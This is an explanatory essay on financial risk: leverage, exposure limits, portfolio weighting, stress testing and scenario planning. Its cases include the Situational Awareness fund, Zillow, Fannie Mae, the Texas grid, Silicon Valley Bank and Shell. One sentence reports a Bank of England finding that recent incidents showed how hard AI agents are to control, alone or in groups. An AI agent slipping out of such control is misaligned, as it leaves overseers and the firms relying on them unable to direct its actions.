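Leverage can ruin a fund that uses no forecasting model. Situational Awareness, a San Francisco hedge fund founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, borrowed heavily to buy shares in chipmakers and data-centre companies. *The market's big AI doubts are exposing the riskiest players* (Morrow and Towfighi) describes its strategy as a bet on the founder's belief that demand for AI would keep growing. Published accounts attribute the fund's July 2026 losses to borrowing and concentrated holdings rather than to a model.

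The fund's leverage on listed shares was about 4, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Nelinkertainen vipu kaatoi hetkessä tähtisijoittajan tekoälyrahaston* (2026), an article on a Finnish investment site. At that level, a 25% fall wipes out the capital behind the shares, and the largest holdings fell by 35% to 47% in July. The fund's bets against software companies, meant as protection, also lost money. On 24 July, Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that the fall had created the most attractive opportunities since early 2025 and asked for more money, but he received none. His lenders were demanding more collateral, and on 30 July he sold the listed shares to Citadel, a larger hedge fund.

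The reported figures don't fully match. A 35% fall at a leverage of 4 would cost 140% of capital, but Barchart's *Billionaire Ken Griffin Just Saved Situational Awareness* (2026) puts the fund's loss for the month at 67%. The fund's unlisted investments, including a stake of about $5 billion in Anthropic, probably explain part of the difference.

Citadel bought most of a $16 billion portfolio at a 10% discount, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel's Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational's Distressed Book* (2026), so selling in a hurry may by itself have cost Aschenbrenner's fund up to $1.6 billion. Over the next five trading days, shares in CoreWeave, one of the fund's main holdings, rose 47%. Aschenbrenner may still prove right about AI, but an investor who borrows can be forced to sell if prices fall over a few weeks, even if the long-term forecast is correct.

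### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, a US property website, started buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell within months, so it had to forecast each home's price three to six months ahead. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the home-buying business. Zillow Group (2021) reported a third-quarter pre-tax loss of $422 million for that segment, including a $304 million write-down on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for.

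On the Zillow Group (2021) earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton said the company had aimed to keep its margin on each home within 2 percentage points of breaking even. Its margin was 5.76% in the second quarter, and it expected a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Zillow had also forecast too low before. Fortune (2021) noted that it predicted at the start of the pandemic that house prices would fall, but they rose to record levels. The second-quarter profit was good news but also a warning, because it was almost three times the margin Zillow had allowed for.

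The number of homes Zillow bought was a separate decision. It purchased 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). The $304 million write-down comes to about $31,000 per home purchased. That is roughly 8% of the price if the homes cost about $400,000 each, the average for the 7,000 homes Zillow was trying to sell to large investors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). If Zillow had purchased only as many homes as it sold, the same error per home would have cost about $95 million.

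Zillow also admitted that it had overestimated how quickly it could expand. It had too few workers to renovate the homes, so it held them longer and needed its forecasts to be right further ahead. Even after deciding to stop, it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter because it had already signed contracts for more homes. A firm that limits only what it owns can miss this exposure, so signed contracts should count towards the limit.

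Some of the overpayment may have been deliberate rather than a forecasting error. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Zillow had intentionally raised its offers earlier in the year to buy more homes. Owners were also probably more likely to accept an offer when it was too high, and only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. A model that is accurate on average for all homes can therefore overestimate the value of the ones the company buys.

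Zillow survived because it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments to cover write-downs and closing costs that it expected to total roughly $720 million to $800 million. Barton said on the call that the company could have blamed freak events and adjusted its models. Instead, it tested its plans for a larger business against errors of the size it had already seen, and found a high likelihood that the business would at some point endanger the whole company.

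### Limits and buffers

A hard exposure limit doesn't depend on recent volatility. If a firm wants to keep at least a share s of its capital after its assets fall by d, its leverage can be no higher than

(1 − s) / d

To keep at least half its capital after its assets fall 25%, for example, a firm needs leverage of 2 or less. Someone still has to choose the 25% figure, but it doesn't change just because markets were calm for a year.

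Firms need different limits for different assets, based on estimates of how far each could fall. LTCM's loss in August 1998 equalled only about 1.4% of its assets, many of which were government bonds, while shares in chipmakers can lose a third of their value in a month. A single limit loose enough for government bonds would permit ruinous positions in shares, and one strict enough for shares would make most bond trading unprofitable. A firm should also limit its share of any one market, since it may have to sell when few others want to buy.

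Buffers protect a firm by absorbing the loss. Suppose a factory uses 100 imported parts a day, at $50 each, and loses $40,000 for every day it stands idle. Keeping an extra 30 days of parts costs about $30,000 a year if storage and financing come to 20% of their value. If a shipping route closes for a month or more, the buffer saves $1.2 million, so it is worth having if the chance of such a closure is above 2.5% a year. The planner only needs to judge whether the probability is above that threshold. A buffer is less worthwhile for parts that spoil or go out of date.

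Capital works in a similar way, but a firm can absorb losses and keep operating only with the capital it holds above the level at which lenders or regulators step in. The cost of a buffer appears in the accounts every year, while the benefit may not appear for decades, so firms are tempted to cut their buffers after a long calm, as LTCM did.

### Equal weights

Firms can also rely less on forecasts when they divide money between investments. The standard method, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, looks for the best trade-off between expected return and variance. If μ is the list of expected returns above the safe interest rate and Σ is the table of variances and covariances, the weights are proportional to

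Σ⁻¹μ

This formula is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose two share funds each have a volatility of 20% a year, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If both have an expected return of 5%, the formula puts half the money in each. If the estimate for one rises to 6%, it gives a holding of 136% of the money in that fund and a 36% short position in the other. With ten years of data, the typical error in the estimated gap between their returns is about 2.8 percentage points, so a gap of one point could easily be chance.

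The simplest alternative is to put the same amount in every asset. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared this rule with 14 optimising models on seven datasets in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009). None consistently did better out of sample. The researchers estimated that, with 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights.

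*In Defense of Optimization* (Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington, 2010) replied that the models had failed because their expected returns came from short samples. With longer samples or simple but plausible assumptions about returns, optimised portfolios usually did better than equal weights. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in *It's All in the Timing* (2012) that the original test had made the standard method aim for extreme returns. They also found that simple rules that shift money towards less volatile assets could beat equal weights, even after trading costs.

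So the dispute is mostly about estimates of expected returns, and neither side defends basing them on a few years of data. Equal weights are a good choice when a firm has no reliable view on which investment will do best, but they don't limit the total amount at risk. A 12% fall would wipe out a portfolio with a leverage of 8.6 even if it were equally weighted, and a portfolio split equally among Situational Awareness's largest holdings would have lost at least 35% in July 2026.

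### Optimising against a worst case

In *robust optimisation*, the analyst still uses the model but gives each uncertain number a range instead of a single estimate. The analyst then works out the worst result each decision could have within those ranges and picks the decision whose worst result is best.

Suppose an investment earns 4% in a normal year and loses 30% in a crash. If p is the chance of a crash, its expected return is

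(1 − p) × 4% − p × 30%

An investor who estimates p at 5% expects to earn 2.3% and buys. An investor who thinks p could be anywhere from 1% to 10% uses the worst figure, 10%, and still expects to earn 0.6%. But if the range extends to 12%, the worst expected return is slightly negative, and an investor following this method doesn't invest.

The method keeps a decision from depending on a single estimate being right, but the answer can depend heavily on where the range ends, which past data rarely settle. The firm gets false comfort if the range is too narrow and may never invest if it is too wide. A related but less cautious method compares regrets, meaning how far each decision falls short of the best one in hindsight.

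### When limits force everyone to sell

Loss limits that protect one fund can make a shock worse for others. Multi-strategy hedge funds divide their money among many teams of traders and set strict loss limits for each. According to the Hindustan Times, many of these funds make a manager start selling once losses exceed 5%, and may shut the team down if losses exceed 7.5%. If a team's positions are worth four times its capital, a 1.25% loss on them reaches the 5% limit.

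When teams trade independently, few of them should reach their limits in the same week, so the fund as a whole is barely affected. In October 2026 many reached them together. Technology shares fell on doubts about AI spending, and Zhen and Sen reported in *Hedge fund returns worsen this week as tech selloff deepens* that losses on crowded AI trades were forcing funds to reduce their positions. They also described a squeeze on shares that many funds had bet against. We would expect this if funds were closing similar trades, because a fund closing a bet against a share has to buy the share back, which pushes up its price.

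Another sign is that *market-neutral* funds, which try to make money whichever way the market moves, lost more than the market. An index of these funds fell 2.48%, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87%, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October*. Crowded selling is a plausible explanation, but the funds may simply have owned too many of the technology shares that fell furthest.

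Accounts differ on how much the funds' selling hurt the market. Goldman Sachs thinks it contributed to the turmoil, according to Dagens PS's *Hedgefonderna blöder efter börsraset* (2026), while the Hindustan Times says the funds were not to blame. That view rests mainly on the crash of 5 November, when the funds had little left to sell. They had sold more on six days in the previous month than they did that day, so their selling could have made October worse even if it didn't contribute to the November crash.

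There is little sign that forecasting models were to blame. Zhen and Sen reported that funds that trade by computer and funds run by stock pickers both lost more than 1% on 22 October. D.E. Shaw's Composite fund, which combines computer and human trading, gained 0.7% over the whole month, according to cash.ch (2026).

The safest way for a fund to avoid forced sales is to start with smaller positions. If a team's positions are worth twice its capital instead of four times, they have to fall 2.5% before the team reaches its 5% loss limit, and it then has about half as much to sell. A fund could also set different limits for different teams, or let them sell over several weeks, but slower selling is risky for the fund. If a team with positions worth four times its capital sells half of them at once, a further 5% fall costs it about 10% of its capital, compared with about 20% if it hasn't started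 selling. The fund bears that extra risk, while much of the benefit of a calmer market goes to its competitors, so each fund has a reason to keep its own limits tight.

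## Stress testing the model and the institution

A *stress test* calculates what a stated severe event would do to a portfolio, institution or model. Zillow ran one when it worked out how much a larger home-buying business would lose if its forecasts were as wrong as before. A stress test doesn't require the event's probability, so a firm can run one even when it has too little data to estimate how likely extreme events are. But a pass applies only to the event the testers chose, and only if they worked out its effects correctly.

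### From a severe event to a decision

A hypothetical lender has 100 million of car loans, funded with 10 million of capital and 90 million of borrowing. It earns 2 million a year before loan losses. If its capital falls below 6 million, its creditors can demand their money back.

The testers start by choosing an event. Here, unemployment rises from 4% to 10% and used-car prices fall by a quarter.

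They then translate the event into inputs for the lender's loss model. The default rate is now 2%, and past data suggest it rises by one point for each one-point rise in unemployment, which gives 8% in this scenario. The lender normally recovers 60% of a defaulted loan by selling the car. After the fall in prices it recovers 45%, so it loses 55%.

The direct loss is 100 million × 8% × 55% = 4.4 million, compared with 0.8 million in a normal year.

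The second-round effects come next. These are the losses caused by people's responses to the first losses. Other lenders are also selling repossessed cars, so prices fall by another 10% and the lender recovers only 40.5%. Its creditors get nervous and raise the interest rate on the 90 million by one percentage point.

The testers compare the result with what the lender can absorb. It has 6.34 million of capital left and passes, though only just.

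This calculation leaves out the lender's AI tool, which approves new loans and would keep running during a recession. The testers therefore also need to write applications as they would look during the recession, run them through the tool and record its decisions. In the first months, many applicants still have good repayment records because people tend to miss payments only after their savings run out. Suppose the tool approves 20 million of new loans and 10% of them default within the year, a higher rate than for the old loans because stricter lenders have turned many of these applicants away. The new loans lose 1.19 million and earn 0.2 million, and the lender fails.

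| | Change (millions) | Capital left (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital plus a year's earnings | | 12.00 |
| Direct loan losses | −4.40 | 7.60 |
| Further fall in car prices | −0.36 | 7.24 |
| Dearer borrowing | −0.90 | 6.34 |
| New loans approved by the tool | −0.99 | 5.35 |

The last step is to act on the result. The lender could raise another 0.65 million of capital. It could also decide now that if unemployment rises by two points, it will cap new loans at 6.8 million over the following year, which would keep it just above the minimum. With the cap, it would lose some good customers if the rise turned out to be brief.

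A real test should run month by month, because the loans that a tool approves in March are part of the loan book in April. The testers should also record whether the monitoring alarms go off and how many applications the tool refers to staff. A tool can also fail by rejecting everyone, which would protect the lender's capital for a while but might eventually leave it with no business.

Stress tests of tools built on language models need invented text, such as news reports and company statements, as well as shocked numbers. The tools' answers vary from run to run, so testers have to run each case several times. If testers replay the 2008 financial crisis with the real names and dates, they may be testing the model's memory instead of its judgement.

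### Three ways to choose the event

A *historical* stress test applies the changes in prices and rates from a past event, such as the 2008 crisis, to today's portfolio. Because those changes did occur together, nobody can dismiss the scenario as impossible. But a future event could be worse than any on record, and the firm may now hold assets that didn't exist during the past event.

A *hypothetical* test uses an event the testers invent. It can be something that has never happened, such as the loss of a major cloud provider, but the testers have to decide how everything else would respond. They may also avoid events that would embarrass the people who commissioned the test.

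A *reverse* stress test starts from failure and searches for events that would cause it. Assuming its borrowing costs still rise, the car lender fails once loan losses exceed 5.1 million. Unemployment would have to reach about 10.6% to cause that if car prices fall as before, or about 14.8% if they hold up. With the tool's 20 million of new loans included, 8.9% is enough when prices fall. US unemployment reached 10% in 2009, so this last case is plausible. The search should also cover failures that don't involve defaults, such as creditors refusing to renew their loans to the lender.

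When many combinations of events would cause failure, the testers can look for the most plausible one. Thomas Breuer and colleagues set out a method in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009). In a simple version, x is the list of market moves, w the amount held in each asset, Σ the table of variances and covariances, and L the loss that would ruin the firm. The testers look for the x that minimises

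xᵀΣ⁻¹x, subject to wᵀx = −L

The quantity xᵀΣ⁻¹x measures how far the moves are from an ordinary year, allowing for how the assets usually move together. The answer is

x = −L × Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Suppose a fund holds 100 million of shares and 100 million of bonds, with volatilities of 20% and 8% a year, and a loss of 40 million would ruin it. If the correlation between them is −0.3, the most plausible way to lose that much is a 38% fall in shares and a fall of less than 2% in bonds. If the correlation is +0.6, it is a 30% fall in shares and a 10% fall in bonds. Under the normal curve, and ignoring average returns, a loss at least that large has a 1.9% chance in the first case and 5.9% in the second. A fund that had used correlations from before 2022 would have looked for the wrong combination of losses. Testers should repeat the search for ruinous scenarios with correlations from other market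 regimes.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The US government once relied on a single stress test to decide how much capital Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed. By mid-2008 the two companies owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), began using the test in 2002. Prominent economists concluded that a company meeting its standard had effectively no risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over, and the Treasury eventually put in $187.5 billion.

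In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated how default and early repayment depend on features such as a loan's age and its size relative to the home's value. It adjusted the results to reflect the worst regional losses it could find, on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. Each quarter it applied the model to the companies' current loans, assuming that house prices would move as they had in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993. It then added up ten years of income and losses.

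The house-price path was too mild. It fell 11% from peak to trough, while actual prices fell almost 18% after 2006. The path also rose 2% over the first ten quarters, when new loans become increasingly likely to default.

But a harsher path would not have been enough, because the model's estimate of how house prices affect defaults was also wrong. OFHEO had fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. Even when Frame and colleagues gave it the actual path of house prices and interest rates, it forecast that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years. The true figure was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

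Refitting the same model every quarter cut the errors in the housing slump by about half. In data from before 2000, loans for more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as loans for less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the re-estimated ratio was 16. Adding more variables helped further, with local unemployment and county house prices making the most difference and borrowers' credit scores adding little.

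The law required the companies to hold capital of at least 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed. Under OFHEO's own house-price path, the old model's estimated losses did not pass that level until the third quarter of 2008, just as the companies failed. The re-estimated model passed it three quarters earlier, and the version with more variables five quarters earlier. Given the actual fall in house prices, the best version passed it by the third quarter of 2006. That last result is partly hindsight, since nobody in 2006 had that price path, but re-estimating the model required only data available at the time.

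Even the best version implied that the companies could have survived the same slump with no capital at all if it had come two years earlier. Frame and colleagues find this implausible and trace it to the assumption of "no new business", under which the test counted only loans already on the books. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 had been made in 2006 and 2007. The car lender makes the same mistake if it leaves out the loans its tool will approve. In 2002 the General Accounting Office advised against including new business, because any assumption about it would be speculative. That objection is fair when people will choose the loans, but when a program will choose them, the lender can reduce the guesswork by running it.

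OFHEO had a reason to leave the model alone, since any material change would have been slow and cumbersome. The law required it to disclose the whole test, and it had published every equation and parameter. A better warning might also have been awkward to act on. To meet a sudden demand for capital, the companies might have had to cut back their business or raise fees, which would have made mortgages harder to get during a housing slump.

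### The Texas grid in February 2021

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas electricity grid, published a winter assessment in November 2020. It expected about 82.5 GW of supply. Its extreme case assumed demand of 67.2 GW, based on the cold of 2011, and outages of about 14 GW at gas, coal and nuclear plants. That left a little over 1 GW to spare.

In mid-February 2021, ERCOT estimated that demand would have reached 76.8 GW if it had not cut customers off. That was 14% above the extreme case, but the larger error was in supply. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversee grid reliability, found in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021) that an average of 34 GW of generation was unavailable for more than two days. This figure covers all types of plant, so it isn't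 exactly comparable with ERCOT's 14 GW, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. At the worst point ERCOT cut 20 GW of demand, and more than 4.5 million people lost power.

The cold simultaneously raised demand, froze equipment at power plants and reduced the gas supply. Outage rates from milder winters gave little indication of this. The plants' own specifications were also a poor guide. FERC and NERC found that 81% of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the minimum the units were supposed to withstand.

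The power cuts also reduced the supply of gas to power stations, because many gas wells and processing plants run on electricity. Most of the wells and plants surveyed had not been listed as sites to protect from power cuts. An operator could add this effect to a stress test by reducing the gas supply each time the test cuts power to customers, then recalculating the outages.

A good demand forecast would not have prevented the blackouts. If ERCOT had forecast 76.8 GW exactly and kept its assumption about outages, it would have expected a shortage of about 8 GW and prepared for a much smaller emergency than the one that occurred.

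### Falling rates in the test, rising rates in the market

The Federal Reserve publishes a severe scenario each year to test large US banks. In the scenario published in February 2022, unemployment rose to 10%, short-term interest rates stayed near zero and the ten-year government bond yield fell below 1%. Instead, inflation led the Fed to raise its policy rate from almost zero to more than 4.5% within a year, and the ten-year yield roughly doubled to about 4%. The severe scenario published in February 2023 had unemployment rising to 10% again and short-term rates falling back to almost zero.

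A month later Silicon Valley Bank failed. At the end of 2022 it held about $91 billion of bonds that it planned to keep until they matured. Their average duration was about six years, so each one-point rise in yields cut their value by roughly 6%, or over $5 billion. The unrealised loss had reached about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's equity. Yields fell in the Fed's scenario, so the bonds would have gained value, and a harsher recession with even lower rates would have increased the gain.

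The Fed never stress tested Silicon Valley Bank, which had grown so recently that its first test was not due until 2024. Even a test with rising interest rates might have missed the problem, because accounting rules let the bank leave losses on its bonds out of its reported capital unless it had to sell them. The bank failed after depositors learned of the losses and withdrew $42 billion in one day. A useful test would have had to include how higher rates could lead to withdrawals, and how withdrawals could force the bank to sell its bonds.

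The Fed's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that when the bank's own models of interest-rate and cash risk showed it was outside its limits, the bank changed the assumptions to reduce the measured risk. The Fed added an experimental market shock with higher inflation to its 2023 stress test, but applied it only to the trading books of the largest banks.

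### Testing the link as well as the event

In all three cases the testers put too much confidence in one scenario, and in Texas and at OFHEO they also relied on an old relationship between the event and the loss. Making the scenario more severe addresses only part of the problem, and it has a cost. Frame and colleagues point out that a regulator could choose a scenario so extreme that the companies would never fail, but the extra capital might cost more than the benefit it brings.

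Varying the assumed link between unemployment and defaults takes little work by comparison. The car lender assumed that each point of unemployment adds one point to the default rate. If it adds one and a half, defaults reach 11%, loan losses come to about 6.5 million and capital falls to about 4.6 million before the tool approves any new loans. The lender estimated the link from one mild recession, so an error that size is quite possible.

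The choice of model can hide the problem entirely. Suppose the lender estimates defaults with a decision tree, and unemployment never went above 7% in the lender's data. The tree gives the same forecast for 10% unemployment as for 7%, which is defaults of 5%. The test then shows 8.1 million of capital left, before any new loans, and the managers may conclude that they can afford to lend more. Raising unemployment to 15% in the scenario would not change this result. Testers can catch the fault by making the event steadily worse and checking whether the loss keeps growing.

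### What people mean by an "AI stress test"

The same phrase now covers three different tests, which involve different data and often different staff. The first measures how well firms would cope with a cyberattack by people using AI. The second estimates what they would lose if the prices of AI companies' shares and debt collapsed. The third, which includes the car lender's extra step, examines what the AI tools inside financial firms would do during a shock.

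The House of Commons Treasury Committee's call for AI-specific tests, made on 20 January 2026 in its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), belongs mainly with the third. The committee wanted the tests to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks", a phrase Breeden quotes in her reply for the Bank of England. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) describes these as shocks triggered by automated systems. The committee also had cyberattacks in mind. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), it noted that neither the Bank nor the Financial Conduct Authority ran AI-specific cyber or market stress tests.

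According to Breeden's letter, the Bank is building scenarios for how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets, and wants its wider stress tests to cover a broad range of them. It is also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. Separately, it is working on simulations of trading agents to study how AI tools behave. The letter does not commit the Bank to asking each lender or fund to run its own tools on shocked inputs and report the resulting decisions.

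The cyber work is the furthest along. In the Bank of England's voluntary *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, important financial firms work through a major disruption and how they would recover from it. The 2026 round, launched in April, concerns the failure of a cloud provider and other outside suppliers, with findings due in summer 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), citing the Bank's November stability report, says the 2027 round will include a scenario involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It adds that 88% of firms in an official survey expected these models' cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

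There are good reasons to test for cyberattacks first. The European Systemic Risk Board warned in July that AI models favour attackers over defenders in the short to medium term (PYMNTS, *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*, 2026). The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for November mentions recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, alone or in groups. But recovering from a cyberattack within hours would not show a bank whether its credit model would keep lending into a recession.

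The Bank of England's July report estimated that a hypothetical fall in AI shares that spread to other markets could reduce UK GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). The damage could grow because AI companies increasingly pay for their expansion with debt, as Breeden notes.

The Bank also runs *system-wide exploratory scenarios*, in which banks, insurers and funds work through the same shock together, so that the Bank can see how one firm's response affects the others. The current exercise, the second of its kind, covers private markets and should end in 2027. Its scenario is a recession that includes a fall in AI valuations. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story from October, cites unnamed sources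 who said that AI turmoil was one option for the next exercise and that the Bank had made no decision. The story lists worries about share prices, cyberattacks and trading agents, so an exercise on "AI turmoil" could be any of the three tests, or a mixture.

A system-wide exercise would be a good place to test AI tools, because a firm testing its tools alone has to guess what other firms will sell. But if participants only describe what they expect to do, the exercise will record what managers believe about their tools. The Bank would learn more by having firms run the tools and submit the resulting decisions.

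### Can AI write the scenarios?

Committees tend to imagine crises like the last one. A program can produce thousands of scenarios in the time a committee needs for one, but it depends on how the program works whether any of them go beyond the historical record.

One approach is to train a neural network to turn random numbers into artificial market moves that resemble past ones. *Tail-GAN* (2022), by Rama Cont and colleagues, trains the network to reproduce the value-at-risk and expected shortfall of chosen trading strategies, so that training emphasizes large losses. The network still learns about large losses from those on record, so it may have the same limit as the AI weather model trained without strong cyclones.

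The network's design can also make extreme falls too rare. Many of these networks start from normally distributed random numbers, and the output of a network made of ReLUs eventually follows a straight line as the input grows. Suppose a random input of three standard deviations produces a 6% fall in shares, and the output stays proportional to the input beyond that point. A 12% fall then needs an input of six standard deviations. A fall of at least 6% occurs in about one artificial day in 740, and a fall of at least 12% in about one in a billion. Under the fat-tailed t curve, doubling the size of the fall would divide its probability by only about eight, which gives one day in roughly 6,000. A million days of artificial data would contain about 170 falls of at least 12% under the t curve and almost certainly none from the network.

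*Pareto GAN* (2021), by Todd Huster and colleagues, showed that this weakness comes from how such networks are built, and proposed starting from fat-tailed random numbers instead. That produces larger shocks, but someone has to estimate how fat the tail should be. This estimate is fragile, as the hypothetical portfolio with one 15 million loss showed.

Language models work from descriptions instead of price records, which gives them an advantage with events that nobody at the firm has considered. A supply planner could ask for fifty ways to lose a key part and get a few that never came up in the company's meetings, because someone wrote about them in another industry. Language models can also quickly produce a first estimate of an event's losses, as DeepSeek did for the US tariff. But a fluent scenario can contain inconsistent figures, such as loan defaults that fall in a deep recession without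 any government help.

Researchers could test whether a language model can describe shocks in advance by asking it to list a hundred severe events that could happen after a given date. To avoid look-ahead leakage, they would use a model trained only on text from before that date. They would then count how many of the shocks that followed were on the list. They would need to decide beforehand what counts as a match, since "a disruption to trade" would match something in almost any year. They would also need a list from human experts for comparison.

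Firms can already use learning programs for the narrower job of searching for failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues put an aircraft collision-avoidance system in a simulator and had a program search for the most likely sequences of events that still ended in a near miss. The car lender could set up a similar search, varying unemployment, car prices and the timing of missed payments until the loans the tool approved bankrupted the company. This might turn up a slow recession that does more damage than a sudden one, because repayment records stay clean for longer and the tool keeps lending. The search can find combinations that nobody has thought of, but only from the things the simulator includes. It can't find a run on the lender, for example, if the simulator leaves out creditors' ability to withdraw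 their money.

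## Planning with scenarios instead of probabilities

*Scenario planning* helps a firm choose what to do next, whereas a stress test examines commitments it has already made. Planners describe several futures, work out how each possible plan would turn out in each of them, and look for a plan that does acceptably in all. They don't calculate a single loss figure, and they don't have to say which future is most likely. The car lender's stress test showed how much capital it would have left after a recession. A scenario exercise might compare how making more car loans and moving into other kinds of lending would turn out if people bought fewer cars, or if carmakers did the lending themselves.

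### Choosing between three plans

Suppose a manufacturer has to decide how to buy parts next year. It could order only enough to meet forecast demand, hold a buffer stock, or add a second supplier. The table shows its profit, in millions, for each choice in three possible futures.

| Plan | Calm | Slump | Supply cut | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 10 | 2 | −20 | 24 |
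| Hold a buffer stock | 7 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Add a second supplier | 8 | 3 | −2 | 6 |

If supply is cut, the buffer earns 4 million and following the forecast loses 20 million. Following the forecast therefore has a *regret*, or shortfall from the best plan, of 24 million. Under the *minimax regret* rule, planners choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the buffer. Economists usually credit the rule to Leonard Savage.

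The rule needs no probabilities, so planners can use it when nobody can estimate them, but it wastes money when the probabilities clearly matter. If the chance of a slump is 7% and the chance of a supply cut is only 2%, following the forecast earns 8.8 million on average and the buffer earns 6.4 million, yet a planner using the rule would still choose the buffer.

The rule's answer can also change when someone adds a plan that nobody would choose. Suppose an insurer offers a policy that costs 6 million and pays 13 million in a slump. If the manufacturer bought it and otherwise followed the forecast, it would earn 4 million in a calm year and 9 million in a slump, and lose 26 million in a supply cut. The rule rejects this plan because its largest regret is 30 million. But the plan raises the best result in a slump from 3 million to 9 million, which raises the buffer's largest regret to 10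 million. The rule now picks the second supplier, whose largest regret is still 6 million.

Planners can avoid both problems by working out which probabilities would change the decision. If the chance of a slump is 7% and the chance of a supply cut is p, the expected profits in millions are

- follow the forecast: 9.44 − 30p
- add a second supplier: 7.65 − 10p
- hold a buffer stock: 6.44 − 3p

Following the forecast is best if p is below about 9%, the second supplier is best between about 9% and 17%, and the buffer is best above that. The planners don't need a precise estimate of p, only a judgment about which range it falls in. If they think it is somewhere between 10% and 15%, they can choose the second supplier without agreeing on an exact figure.

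They may only be able to say that it lies between 5% and 25%. The second supplier is still a reasonable choice, because its expected profit is within 0.8 million of the best plan's anywhere in that range. The thresholds depend on the other estimates, and move to 7% and 23% if the chance of a slump is 20%. If losing 20 million would bankrupt the manufacturer, expected profit is a poor guide, and the company should probably not follow the forecast unless a supply cut is extremely unlikely.

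### How Shell built its scenarios

The manufacturer's planners started with three futures already chosen. The best-known method for choosing such futures comes from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where the French economist Pierre Wack and his colleague Ted Newland developed it in the early 1970s. Since 1965, Shell had planned with a system that forecast six years ahead by assuming that existing trends would continue.

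An early trial in France combined two uncertainties: how much natural gas would be available to compete with oil, and whether France would open an oil market that favoured national companies. Two outcomes for each gave four scenarios. Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios* that the scenarios led only to simplistic, conflicting strategies. He concluded that scenarios which merely combine obvious uncertainties do little to help people make decisions.

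The resulting method begins by separating what is already bound to happen from what is still uncertain. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, people can predict that its effects will reach Benares, far downstream, about a week later.

The planners then study the people whose choices will determine the outcomes that are still uncertain. Shell's team looked at each oil-exporting country's reserves and at how much income it could usefully spend. No country had both large reserves and a use for much more income, so none had a good reason to keep raising output as fast as importers wanted. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. Iran's reserves would start to fall within a few years, so it would do better to raise prices than to pump more.

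Next the planners turn this analysis into scenarios. In September 1972 Wack's team presented two groups of scenarios to Shell's top managers. In one group, a disruption in oil supply came around 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. These scenarios differed in whether private companies dealt with the disruption, governments stepped in, or nobody solved it. The other group described what would have to happen for the world to have enough energy.

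One scenario in the second group needed three "miracles". Oil companies had to find enough new oil in every region, exporters had to pump as much as their customers wanted, and there could be no war or accident that required spare capacity. Shell's explorers put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each region. Even with only three regions, the chance of finding enough in all of them would be 2.7% if the outcomes were independent. The team included this scenario to show managers how much they were taking for granted in their existing plans.

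Shell then asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their current strategies against two of the disruption scenarios. In 1973 the team added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years later, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for something that didn't happen. This is the same comparison as in the manufacturer's table.

Wack thought the work had succeeded only if managers changed their minds about how the oil market worked. The 1972 round was a disappointment by that standard, because no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. He later thought that six scenarios had been far too many. According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a profile based on both of his 1985 articles, he recommended at most four and ideally three: one that matched what managers already expected and two that described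 different worlds. If the three differ only in one number, such as the oil price, managers tend to pick the middle one. Shell settled on two scenarios from 1989, according to Wilkinson and Kupers's *Living in the Futures* (2013).

### What Shell did and did not anticipate

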